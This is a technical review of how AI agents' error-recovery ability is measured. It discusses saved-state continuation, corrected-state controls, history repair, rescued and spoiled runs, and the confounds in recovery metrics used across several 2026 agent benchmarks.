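No agent at any point noticed more than 44.0% of the errors or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. These errors are hard to notice because the median error became evident only 17 steps after it happened.

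GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but completed fewer tasks when they started 25 steps after the error instead of 20. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences become easier to see as they spread, while the cause becomes harder to trace because agents keep only the latest 20 screenshots. That is plausible, but the two sets of states also differ. Only runs that were long enough have a state 25 steps after the error, and the number of states falls from 273 to 231.

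Noticing an error helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs in which the agent recognised the error passed the final check, compared with 12.2% of the others. Single runs can't succeed more often than the best of three, yet both figures are well above the average of about 7% for completing a task at least once in three attempts. The two sets of figures must therefore use different checks of success or different runs, so the small difference between recognised and unrecognised errors should be treated with some caution.

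Testing each agent on its own failures is more realistic but makes comparisons between agents much weaker. A strong agent has fewer failures than a weak one, and they tend to come from harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's best completion rates are 4.5%, 5.3% and 7.7%, which match one success in 22, 19 and 13 states. If its sets were that small, its 0% rates at other points mean little.

Starting from failures also leaves out every error that the agent repaired the first time. Suppose an agent always repairs half of its errors and never the other half. Its recovery rate is 50%, but its failed runs contain only errors that it never repairs, so it would score zero in this test. The scores therefore describe how often an agent fixes an error on a new attempt after failing to fix it before. SecondChance has less of this bias because Dokme and colleagues also took errors from successful runs.

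The states in CUA-Recovery allow a matched comparison when a different agent resumes from them, and Hu and colleagues made one with a model they had trained on recoveries. *ReTerm* (2026), on training agents to recover in a terminal, uses the same approach on a small scale. A baseline model and a recovery-trained one resume from the same environment and history in five chosen cases, all from the untrained base model's runs. Five cases can illustrate how the two models behave, but they are too few to measure a difference between them.

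*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) introduces GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 test cases covering 11 types of error that agents make in practice when working through a screen. It, too, found that agents struggle to notice and recover from these errors. Hu and colleagues point out that the benchmark's tasks are short and its data hasn't been released, so others can't yet run new agents from the same states.

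A better design would have every agent continue from every agent's errors, including its own. Comparing agents on the same errors would show which is better at repair, and comparing an agent's results on its own errors with its results on others' errors would show whether it has trouble seeing its own mistakes. SecondChance already comes close to this, since its ten open-weight models both supplied the errors and took the test. But it has 129 errors in total, so each model would have only about 13 of its own.

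## Comparing with a run in which the error is already fixed

Even from a matched state, a more capable agent is more likely to finish the task after repairing the error. The corrected-state control accounts for this advantage with another run, in which the experimenter repairs the error at the saved point and the same agent continues from there.

In the invoice example, the repaired payment list shows one $400 payment instead of two, and the invoice is still unmarked. If the agent copies the wrong invoice number in this run, that failure is unrelated to recovering the extra $400.

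### Dividing one success rate by the other

The agent's success rate from the broken state, divided by its success rate from the repaired state, estimates how often it repairs the error. In the simple two-parameter model, the first rate is the repair probability *r* times the probability of completing the remaining steps, and the second is just the probability of completing those steps, so the ratio is *r*.

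The two agents that had 15 steps left and both repaired 70% of their errors now get the same score:

| Agent | Success from the broken state | Success from the repaired state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs in 2% of later steps | 64% | 91.4% | 0.7 |
| Errs in 10% of later steps | 44% | 63.3% | 0.7 |

The ratio equals the repair probability only under certain assumptions:

- The task must fail whenever the agent leaves the error in place. If an agent with *r* = 0.7 still passes 30% of the runs in which it repairs nothing, the ratio rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.
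- The agent must work as well after its own repair as after the experimenter's. An agent that errs in 2% of steps normally but in 10% after meeting an error would have a ratio of about 0.49 with *r* still at 0.7. A repair that uses up a limited number of steps has a similar effect.
- Repair and finishing must not go together across tasks. Suppose an agent repairs and finishes with probability 0.9 each on half of the tasks, and 0.3 each on the other half. It repairs 60% of errors on average, but the pooled ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75, because tasks that it seldom finishes hardly count.
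- The errors must be fixable. If one in five is not, an agent that repairs every other error gets 0.8.

Whether 0.49 is a mistake depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who only cares about undoing the error would want 0.7. But an agent that becomes careless after a fault has arguably recovered badly, which is a reason to prefer 0.49.

### What happened when the harness made the repair

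Dokme and colleagues ran this control on 18 saved errors from BFCL, the benchmark of scripted requests. For each error, they had a series of tool calls that undid it. Ten open-weight models continued from each state, for a total of 180 runs per condition. In one condition, the repair plan also listed the exact corrective calls, but the model still had to make them. In the corrected-state condition, the harness made those calls.

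| Starting point | Runs that ended with the error corrected | Runs that finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start | (no error) | 64 |
| Broken state, no help | 4 | 3 |
| Broken state, repair plan | 48 | 27 |
| Broken state, plan with exact calls | 74 | 33 |
| Repaired state | 163 | 83 |

Repairing the state raised success from 1.7% with unaided continuation to 46.1%, a gain of 44.4 points (95% interval 30.0 to 60.0). But the models still failed 97 of the 180 runs from the repaired state. The repair therefore eliminated about 80 of the 177 unaided failures, and the other 97 or so would probably have happened without the error.

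That split doesn't make finishing the bigger problem, because the success rate is the repair rate multiplied by the rate of finishing after a repair. If the unaided models had finished the task every time they corrected the error, they would have had four successes instead of three. Better finishing would add very few successes until the models repair errors more often, and even with perfect repair, more than half of the runs would still fail.

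With more detailed help, more runs corrected the error but then failed to finish the task. Giving models the exact calls instead of only the plan raised the correction rate by 14.4 points (interval 5.8 to 23.5) but the complete recovery rate by only 3.3 points (−1.2 to 8.2). That is 26 more corrected errors and six more finished tasks. At the 46% success rate of runs that start with the error already fixed, 26 more corrections would have led to about 12 more finished tasks, so the extra corrections may have come from weaker models or harder tasks. Even with the exact calls, models left the error uncorrected at the end of 106 of the 180 runs.

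The researchers observed corrections directly, so we can check the ratio against them. Dividing the successes in each condition by the 83 successes from the repaired state gives 4% with no help, 33% with the plan and 40% with the exact calls. The models corrected 2%, 27% and 41% of the errors, respectively. The agreement is encouraging, but the results are pooled across ten models, and the ratio with no help is based on three successful runs.

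A clean start is not a good substitute for the repaired state. It produced 64 successes, a rate 10.6 points lower, though the interval for the difference runs from 25.3 points lower to 2.0 points higher. One possible reason for a gap is that part of the task is already done in the repaired state. Using the clean start as the denominator would raise the repair plan's ratio from 33% to 42%.

The model also undid the supplied repair at least once in 20 of the 180 runs, and 17 runs ended with it undone. These count as failures to finish in the control, although keeping a repair in place could just as well be considered part of recovery.

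On financial-model tasks where an agent hit at least one error, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) found that MiniMax M2.5 fixed one or more errors in 47% of tasks but passed only 9%, while Opus 4.6 fixed one or more in 50% and passed 45%. MiniMax may be poor at finishing tasks, or it may have fixed one error and left others. Runs that start with every error repaired would distinguish these explanations, but *SpreadsheetBench 2* doesn't include them.

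### Repairing the history along with the state

The experimenter also has to decide what the saved history should say about the error. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show how much this decision matters. They stopped an agent on AppWorld tasks just after it wrote to a database. They then independently varied whether the database contained the write and whether the reply in the history reported success or failure. gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 continued from each combination, in 1,040 runs over 65 kinds of task.

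| Database | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write missing | 28.5% of tasks completed | 45.4% |
| Write present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

If we treat the missing write as the error, the correct repaired state has the write present and a reply that reports success. Dividing by that state's 48.8% gives a ratio of 93% when the reply admits the failure and 58% when it falsely reports success. These models coped well when the history disclosed the failure, but much less well when it concealed the failure.

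If the experimenter restores the database but leaves the failure message in the history, success from this half-repaired state is only 38.5%. The ratio for the visible failure then becomes 45.4 ÷ 38.5, or 118%, which is impossible for a share of errors repaired. The false failure message made the models redo finished work. Where the write had added a database row, claude-sonnet-5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the reply truthfully reported success. Only the failure message includes an explicit statement that no data changed, so the truth of the message may not explain the whole effect.

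Cleaning only the history is no better. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used 319 saved states in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. They rewrote the agent's call so that it appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid. The models then got 44% of the next few entries right, down from 50%. When the researchers kept the mistake in the history and added a note with the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length.

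*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that if an error changed the environment, repairing the history but leaving the environment damaged creates a combination that real runs would not produce. Measuring the error's full effect requires either changing the history and the environment's state together or starting a new branch from before the error.

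Dokme and colleagues carried out the corrective calls and also added them to the history, which then contains a mistake followed by its repair. This history is consistent, but it differs from that of an agent that never went wrong, and Letta's results suggest that the record of earlier mistakes can itself hurt the next agent. The 44.4-point gain is therefore the combined effect of a repaired environment and an extended history.

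Branching from before the error avoids writing any history by hand. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), a paper about training one model with guidance from another, compares several runs that continue from an error with several that roll it back, and gives both the same remaining budget. It labels an error recoverable if at least half of the continuing runs succeed. It labels an error irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter of the continuing runs succeed but at least half of the rolled-back runs do. It labels all other errors ambiguous. An agent sent back to before an error may make it again, so its success rate there depends partly on how well it avoids the error, which is a drawback for measuring repair.

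### Rescued failures and spoiled successes

A recovery step can also do damage. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the error in place and varied whether the harness took a recovery step. Their agent, the model Qwen3-14B, did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through a task, the harness replaced what the agent saw with what it had seen two actions earlier, without changing the household. They then split the run into two copies with the same state and history. In one, the harness ran an extra "look" command, called a refresh, to show the agent the current scene. In the other, the agent continued without a refresh.

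A pair of runs is a rescue if the agent fails without the refresh and succeeds with it, and a harm if the reverse happens. In the remaining pairs, both runs succeed or both fail. The average effect of the refresh is the rescue rate minus the harm rate.

In 106 tasks where the agent had the outdated view, the refresh rescued 17 runs and harmed 10, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 16.0. When the agent's view was correct, the refresh rescued two runs and harmed six. In a separate set of 100 tasks, the net gain was 4 points with the outdated view and zero with the correct one.

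The eight outcomes that changed when the view was already correct show that an extra step can flip a result without repairing anything. Xiao and colleagues also tested a refresh that sent the command but hid the scene from the agent. On 65 tasks, with the recovery step four actions after the outdated view, the full refresh rescued ten runs and the blind one rescued eight of the same ten. Most of the rescues therefore didn't depend on the agent seeing the correct information, and counting all ten as repairs of an outdated view would overstate the effect of that information.

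Landeg and Tambe give a simple identity for this trade-off. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), Landeg and Tambe study a controller that makes a robot arm retrace its movements when a predictor expects failure. Let S and F be the shares of runs that succeed and fail without the recovery step. If the step turns a fraction *c* of the failures into successes and a fraction *b* of the successes into failures, the success rate changes by

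*c*F − *b*S

The step helps only if the rescued failures outnumber the spoiled successes, which means that *b*/*c* must be smaller than F/S.

For example, Xiao and colleagues give the full breakdown for 93 ALFWorld tasks that the agent could finish in an unmodified run. The refresh came one action after the outdated view. Without the refresh, the agent succeeded in 63 tasks and failed 30. The refresh turned 15 of the 30 failures into successes and four of the 63 successes into failures, so *c* is 50% and *b* is 6.3%. The success rate rose by 11 tasks out of 93, or 11.8 percentage points.

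Suppose a stronger agent succeeds in 95% of runs without the refresh, and the refresh rescues the same fraction of failing runs and harms the same fraction of successful ones. The success rate then changes by 0.5 × 5% − 0.063 × 95%, a loss of 3.5 points. At these rates, the refresh stops helping once the agent succeeds about 89% of the time without it. General skill therefore affects the measured value of a recovery step even when the step works equally well. One of the robot policies that Landeg and Tambe tested gained 7.4 points from backtracking on long tasks, where it had succeeded 61.0% of the time, and lost 0.2 points on a set of shorter tasks, where it had succeeded 94.7% of the time. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the baseline success rate may not be the only reason.

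A harness can limit the harm by choosing when to act. Xiao and colleagues trained a small predictor on their paired runs to decide when a refresh was worthwhile, then tested it on 75 new tasks under four conditions. Over the 300 runs, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 runs rescued and two harmed. The predictor never triggered a refresh when the agent's view was correct. A simpler rule, which refreshed whenever something looked wrong and did so about as often, raised success by 2.0 points. The one-point difference could be due to chance.

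The same experiment also contains a corrected-state control, since the runs with a correct view have the same history up to that point and no error. Without any refresh, the agent finished 81.3% of the 75 tasks with the correct view, 60.0% with the view from two actions earlier and 72.0% with a message that the view was unavailable. As ratios to the correct-view rate, these are 74% for the outdated view and 89% for the missing one. As in AppWorld, the agent coped better with the visible fault. But because its later views were correct, it could finish some tasks without noticing the error, so these ratios measure tolerance of the error as well as repair.

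### Restoring the state and repeating the runs

Live services make it hard to start two runs from the same point. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) replayed failed runs by groups of cooperating agents on web tasks. Their tool returned the recorded replies up to a chosen step and then let the agents run live. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because it had received too many. An evaluator could mistake that rejection for an agent failure.

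Restoring a database may not restore everything else the agent was using. Pakhomov and colleagues could restore the AppWorld database and the history, but not the working memory of the program in which the earlier agent had run its code. Every continuation therefore began in a fresh session, without the variables from the earlier steps. This affects the broken and repaired runs alike, so it doesn't necessarily bias the ratio, but both success rates may be lower than in an uninterrupted run.

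Even a perfect copy of the state doesn't guarantee the same outcome twice. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs and repeated each task three times from the start with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed. When they replayed the failed runs up to the point of failure and changed nothing, the same failure recurred only 81% of the time, as judged by a language model. The evaluator therefore has to run both states several times, as with clean runs.

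Estimating the ratio takes more runs than estimating either success rate alone, because the uncertainty in both rates affects it. Suppose an evaluator runs each of the two agents with *r* = 0.7 fifty times from each state, all runs are independent, and the observed rates match the true ones. The approximate 95% interval would be 0.56 to 0.88 for the agent that errs in 2% of steps and 0.48 to 1.02 for the one that errs in 10%. Estimating the second agent's ratio to within about 0.1 would take roughly 350 runs from each state. A weaker agent completes the task in fewer runs, so its repair skill is harder to measure even when the ratio removes general skill from the estimate.

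## Recovery scores and how the choice of formula ranks agents

A corrected-state control needs a saved state, a tested repair and often hundreds of runs. Most evaluators have only each agent's clean and faulted success rates, which they combine into one score. The formula they choose can decide which agent ranks first.

### Three formulas that disagree

Suppose agent X succeeds in 90% of clean runs and 60% of faulted runs, and agent Y in 50% and 30%. Which one copes better with faults?

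| Score | Formula | Agent X | Agent Y | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | clean rate − faulted rate | 30 points lost | 20 points lost | Y |
| Ratio | faulted rate ÷ clean rate | 0.67 | 0.60 | X |
| Odds ratio | faulted odds ÷ clean odds | 0.17 | 0.43 | Y |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so X's odds fall from 9 to 1.5 and Y's from 1 to 0.43.

Each formula makes a different assumption about how a fault affects two agents with equal repair skill. The difference assumes the fault lowers both success rates by the same number of points. The ratio assumes it multiplies both rates by the same factor, as in the simple model, where an agent has to repair the fault and then do the task as usual. The odds ratio assumes it makes the task harder by the same amount for both on the log-odds scale, which statisticians often use to model test results.

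If the ratio's assumption is right and both agents repair 60% of faults, Y's success rate falls from 50% to 30% and X's falls from 90% to 54%. X loses 36 points and Y loses 20, and their odds ratios are 0.13 and 0.43, so the difference and the odds ratio both make X, the stronger agent, look worse at repair. If the odds ratio's assumption is right and the fault multiplies both agents' odds of success by 0.43, Y still falls to 30%, but X falls only to 79%. The ratio is then 0.88 for X and 0.60 for Y, which makes X look better at repair. Each score removes the effect of general skill only when its own assumption holds, and two success rates per agent aren't enough to tell which assumption is correct.

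Like the corrected-state ratio, this ratio is best justified when a run can succeed only if the agent repairs the fault. It equals the conditional recovery rate if no agent passes a faulted run after failing the paired clean run.

All three scores also behave badly near 0% or 100%:

- An agent with a clean success rate of 10% can lose at most 10 points, so the difference flatters weak agents.
- The ratio is undefined for an agent that never succeeds in a clean run, and unstable for one that seldom does.
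- The odds ratio exaggerates small changes near 100%. An agent that falls from 99% to 98% has an odds ratio of 0.49, not far from Y's 0.43, although it lost one task in a hundred.

### Relative degradation in AgentPerturb

Relative degradation expresses the ratio as a percentage loss, 100 × (C − P) ÷ C, where C is the clean score and P is the score with a disturbance. It is 33% for X and 40% for Y. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it so that models with low clean scores don't seem robust just because they have fewer points to lose.

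The study tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon. Each task had 12 altered versions, which removed information, added irrelevant information or made information wrong in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. Most of these problems are present when the run starts, so the score measures how well agents tolerate bad inputs more than how well they repair something that goes wrong partway through.

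The formula matters a great deal on Toolathlon. The ranks below are among all ten models, with 1 for the smallest loss:

| Model | Clean | Altered | Points lost (rank) | Relative degradation (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0% | 28.3% | 3.7 (1) | 11.6% (1) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.0% | 29.7% | 4.3 (2) | 12.6% (2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0% | 24.1% | 7.9 (8) | 24.7% (5) |
| Kimi-K3 | 32.0% | 23.0% | 9.0 (10) | 28.1% (6) |
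| Qwen3.8-Max | 12.0% | 7.1% | 4.9 (3) | 40.8% (8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0% | 7.1% | 8.9 (9) | 55.6% (10) |

Qwen3.8-Max is third by points lost and eighth by relative degradation. The odds ratio ranks all ten models in the same order as relative degradation, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when success is rare. In the example of X and Y, the ratio and odds ratio disagree because X has a high clean rate.

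Relative degradation depends heavily on the clean score, and here each model attempted each clean task only once. Qwen's clean score of 12% is three successes in 25 tasks. With two successes, its relative degradation would have been 11%, the best of the ten. With four, it would have been 56%, level with the worst. The 300 altered runs per model don't reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the clean score in the denominator.

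The three models with the lowest clean scores on Toolathlon also had the three largest relative losses, so general capability may still influence the ranking. Xu and colleagues compared relative losses with an outside index of general capability and found that more capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. On APEX-Agents, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although Flash had the higher clean score and the two were one point apart on the index.

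A success rate also doesn't measure how much effort a recovery takes. Altered inputs raised the average number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs by 73%, mainly because of a few very long runs, while the median hardly changed.

### Scoring repair only where the agent met the fault

Two scores in ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, look at what happens after the fault. The benchmark has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. A quarter of the tasks have only one route to the goal, and the others have two or more. Each task runs once with no fault and once with each of four kinds:

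- a temporary error message, which goes away when the agent tries again;
- a permanent error message, which forces the agent to use another tool or stop;
- false data that the tool returns once, such as a negative number of items in stock;
- false data that the tool returns every time.

On tasks with interchangeable tools, the fault occurs in whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent cannot avoid it by choosing a different tool.

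Perturbation Recovery Rate is the number of runs in which the agent recovered divided by the number in which it encountered the fault. An agent recovers by retrying after a temporary fault, taking another route, or stopping when no route is left. Zhu and colleagues describe the score as independent of whether the agent completes the task.

Recovery Cost adds effort. For a run that met the fault, it compares the number of tool calls the agent made after the fault with the smallest number that would have sufficed:

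cost = 1 − (fewest calls ÷ calls made), or 1 if the task failed

An agent that recovers by the shortest path has a cost of 0. The published figure is the average cost over all runs, counting runs in which the agent never encountered the fault as 0. This report multiplies that figure by 100.

These are the results for six of the nine models with the ordinary prompt, averaged over the four levels of task complexity:

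| Model | Clean success | Recovery rate, temporary error message | Recovery rate, permanent error message | Recovery rate, false data once | Recovery Cost, temporary error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 59.7% | 27.7% | 5.1% | 49.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 67.2% | 35.3% | 9.0% | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 84.7% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 48.6% | 24.2% | 11.4% | 56.6 |
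| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 78.0% | 28.4% | 7.1% | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5% | 75.1% | 22.9% | 10.9% | 32.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest clean success rate, but the much weaker Qwen3.5-35B recovered from temporary errors 15 points more often. Perturbation Recovery Rate therefore does not simply measure clean success.

Recovery scores depend on the prompt. In a second set of runs, Zhu and colleagues told the agents that tools might fail and that they should check whether results made sense. Claude's recovery rate for temporary errors rose from 59.7% to 90.6%, and its success rate with those errors rose from 49.0% to 75.5%, almost equal to its success rate without errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery rate when a tool returned false data once rose from 8.1% to 55.0%. A low score with the ordinary prompt may therefore mean that the model was not checking for errors, even if it could recover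 from them.

In the published figures for tasks with two alternative multi-step routes, the recovery rate is separate from task success after temporary errors but apparently not after permanent ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from a temporary error in 93 of 100 runs but completed 78 tasks, so the score gives credit for repairs that didn't lead to success. With a permanent error, its rate of 38.38% corresponds to 38 recoveries in 99 exposed runs, and it completed 38 tasks. The counts also match for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (23 and 23), GLM-5.1 (28 and 28), MiniMax-M2.7 and three Qwen models. Taking another route seems to have counted as recovery only if the agent finished the task that way. If so, the score for permanent errors on these tasks is the success rate among exposed runs, and an agent that switches to the right tool but later makes an unrelated mistake gets no credit.

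General skill affects Recovery Cost in two opposing ways. The metric hurts weak agents by giving the maximum cost to a run that repairs the fault perfectly and then fails for another reason, but it helps them by giving the minimum cost to a run that never reaches the fault. On tasks with temporary errors where a single tool can stand in for the faulty one, Qwen3.5-35B had a cost of 23.8 and GLM-5.1 had 28.5, which ranks Qwen as more efficient. But the recovery rates imply that Qwen met the fault in only 59 of its 100 runs, compared with 95 for GLM. Averaged over only the runs that met the fault, the costs are 40 for Qwen and 30 for GLM, which reverses the order.

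Floors also affect these results. Under the warning prompt, the recovery rate was 54 points lower with false data than with an error message when the fault was temporary, but only 21 points lower when it was permanent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to a floor, since agents recovered from only 38% of permanent faults even with an error message. As a share of the recovery rate with error messages, the drops are 66% and 54%, which are much closer.

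The same caution applies to their finding about scale. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 17.9 points in clean success but only 4.9 points in the recovery rate. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly than basic task execution. But the recovery rate is an average over four kinds of fault, and no open-weight model recovered from more than 29% of either kind of false data, even when warned. If the larger models still could not detect false data, two of the four rates in the average would barely change, however much the models improved at handling error messages.

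### Scores that record only the winner

Recovery tests can also compare actions instead of agents. After an error, a workflow might retry the step, check the current result or hand over to another agent. An evaluator can run each option several times from the same saved state and record which succeeded most often, including any ties. Two batches of runs agree if they produce the same winner or the same tied set, and set agreement is the share of comparisons in which they agree. A high value can easily seem to show that the result is reliable.

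*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a record of winners can't show how often the winning actions succeed. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80% in one environment, while in a second environment they succeed 20% and 10% of the time. Even with an unlimited record of winners and ties, you couldn't tell the two environments apart.

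The proof swaps successes and failures. Take any series of results from the first environment, and build a new series in which the first action succeeds whenever the second one failed, and the second succeeds whenever the first failed. The first action now succeeds 20% of the time, because the second used to fail 20% of the time, and the second action succeeds 10% of the time. These are the rates in the second environment. In each round, the winner stays the same:

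| Original round | New round | Winner in both |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first action succeeds | Only the first action succeeds | First |
| Only the second action succeeds | Only the second action succeeds | Second |
| Both succeed | Both fail | Tie |
| Both fail | Both succeed | Tie |

The running difference between the two actions' totals is therefore also the same after every round, and so is the record of winners. The proof assumes two actions of equal cost with independent success-or-failure results. It also applies to two agents that start from one matched state, so a leaderboard that publishes only each case's winner has the same limitation.

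The choice of formula can change how agents rank. If one agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80% and another's falls from 20% to 10%, they tie on the difference (10 points) and on the odds ratio (0.44). The ratio of the two rates ranks the first agent higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.50.

The average success rate of the two actions is the only extra number needed to solve the problem, because the record of winners already shows the gap between their rates. In a single round, the first action wins alone 18% of the time and the second 8%, so their success rates differ by 10 points. If the average is 85%, the rates are 90% and 80%, and if it is 15%, they are 20% and 10%.

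Agreement between runs can be misleading when recovery is rare. Xu and colleagues ran three actions from each of 12 failed states in Recovery-Bench, repeating each action eight times with each of three GPT-5.6 models. With one run per action, the results for one of the models, Luna, agreed in 85.4% of comparisons, but the selected actions succeeded in only 1.4% of new runs. Every agreement was a tie in which all the actions failed. In 487 of the 864 runs, the model did not follow the required recovery protocol, which still counted as a zero. Choosing actions by agreement led to a success rate of 1.3%, compared with 6.5% when choosing by average result.

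In planning tasks, where most recoveries worked, agreement fell without any loss of quality. For another model, Terra, agreement in one set of tasks dropped from 40.4% to 8.3% as the number of runs per action rose from one to four, because the extra runs broke ties. Success stayed at about 76%.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting agreement together with the share of comparisons in which everything failed, the selected action's success in new runs, and average success over all actions. Evaluators can calculate all four from their existing runs. Xu and colleagues name ToolMaze as a benchmark that relies on set agreement, but Zhu and colleagues reported success rates, recovery rates and costs, so the criticism does not affect their results.

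### Regret compared with the best policy tested

*Recoverability Has a Law* uses a measure called Expected Recovery Regret, which is an agent's average loss minus the average loss of the best possible recovery policy, or way of handling failures, under the same faults. The loss adds up over the run. Each step adds 1 if it ends with an unresolved tool failure, plus a smaller amount for the tokens used, and each later step counts for 10% less than the one before.

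Nobody knows the best possible policy, so the researchers used the best of the policies they tested, such as self-reflection or critique by another step, separately for each model and benchmark. They then predicted regret from the efficiency score, which is the success rate divided by a term that grows with cost:

predicted regret = 10 × (1 − efficiency score)

The weight on cost is a choice. With the paper's value, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at the highest recorded cost has an efficiency score of 0.60, the same as one that succeeds 60% of the time at no cost.

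The abstract claims that recoverability is "not an artifact of model scale or architecture". The paper's own results with one policy on four models don't fit a plain reading of that claim:

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Success rate | Predicted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 | 88.5% | 2.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 92.4% | 2.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 94.7% | 1.86 |
| Thinking V1 | 32 | 96.0% | 1.77 |

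Predicted regret falls with every increase in size, by 28% from the smallest model to the largest. Four models from different developers can't show that size is the cause, but the results don't support independence from scale. The narrower claim in the results section is that larger models recover better while the relation between efficiency and regret stays the same. This table can't test that claim because it contains only predicted regret, which is calculated from the efficiency score.

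Measuring regret would not settle the question, because regret is defined relative to the best policy on the same model. If the best policy succeeds 88% of the time on a small model and 96% on a large one, both models have zero regret when they use it. Regret can rank policies within a model, but it removes most of the difference between models.

The reported numbers also seem inconsistent with the definition of regret, under which the best policy tested should have a regret of exactly zero. The lowest measured regret in the main comparison is 1.87. The researchers acknowledge that sharing one reference policy could explain part of the close match between prediction and measurement, and that they have not yet tried a stronger or weaker reference.

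### Fault robustness in the Princeton reliability score

A group at Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, included recovery in a broad reliability score for 15 models. They ran the models on GAIA, a set of research and office tasks, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They then repeated the tasks with faults such as failed requests and authentication errors, injected with a fixed probability of 0.2. The fault-robustness score is

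min(accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, 1)

It is one of three parts of robustness, which is one of three parts of overall reliability, so it makes up a ninth of the total.

Most models scored close to the maximum, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle technical failures gracefully. That may be true of the faults they tested, but ToolMaze suggests that the result depends on which faults a test contains. After the warning about unreliable tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 99% of its clean success with temporary error messages, 52% with permanent ones and 36% when a tool returned false data once, so a test containing only the easiest faults would give it a near-maximum score.

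The number of faults an agent meets also matters. If the fault probability of 0.2 applies to each tool call, an agent that makes five calls has a 33% chance of meeting no fault, and one that makes 20 calls has a 1% chance. An agent that gives up early would then look more robust than one that keeps working.

Capping the ratio at 1 can make it depend on general skill again. Suppose that faults have no effect on two agents, one with an accuracy of 90% and the other 50%, and that each agent has 130 independent runs with faults and 130 without. By chance, about half of the measured ratios will be above 1, and the formula lowers those to 1 but leaves the rest unchanged. The average score is then about 0.98 for the stronger agent and 0.95 for the weaker one, because the weaker agent's ratio varies more.

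A recovery score reflects the agent only to the extent that the faults reach it. The software that injects faults could also retry failed calls, with a preset chance that the retry works. If it fixed 70% of faults this way, agents that repair 90% and 50% of the faults they see would have combined repair rates of 97% and 85%. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 12, and most of each score would come from the test's retry setting. Evaluators can rule this out by turning off automatic retries and recording which faults the agent saw.

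### What each score needs and leaves in

| Score | Conditions on | Still confounded by | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Nothing | Clean success rate, since weak agents have less to lose | Clean and faulted runs of the same tasks |
| Ratio, relative degradation | The agent's clean success rate | Chance in low clean rates; tasks that agents can finish without a repair | The same, with repeated clean runs |
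| Odds ratio | The agent's clean odds | Clean success rate, if faults multiply success; extreme values near 0% and 100% | The same |
| Perturbation Recovery Rate | Runs that met the fault | Skill at finishing another route; wording of the prompt; which runs get as far as the fault | A log of faults met and of the agent's response to each |
| Recovery Cost | Nothing, since unexposed runs count as zero | Exposure; mistakes made after the repair | Tool calls after the fault and the fewest that would suffice |
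| Set agreement | A saved error state | Ties in which every action fails or every action succeeds | Repeated runs of each action from the same state |
| Expected Recovery Regret | The model and benchmark, through the best policy tested | Which policies the researchers tested; the weight on cost | Failures and token costs at each step, for several policies |
| Princeton fault robustness | The agent's clean accuracy, with a limit of 1 | Number of tool calls; easy faults; retries by the test software; the limit itself | Clean and faulted runs, and a log of faults that reached the agent |

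## Whether recovery is a separate capability

The methods described so far try to remove general capability from recovery scores, which is worthwhile only if a separate recovery skill remains. Researchers hold three views on whether one does, and Sah and colleagues express two of them in the same paper.

### Three views of recovery

Letta holds that recovery is a separate capability, "orthogonal" to performance from a fresh start, because the five models it tested ranked differently on the two. Sah and colleagues likewise call task competence and recovery "distinct dimensions", citing the drop from a clean success rate of 84% to a conditional recovery rate of 47%.

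The paper later introduces the fault at different times and concludes that recovery is a "phase-dependent systems property rather than a single scalar capability". On this view, a recovery score depends on the agent, its tools and when the fault occurs, so no single score can measure the model's recovery ability.

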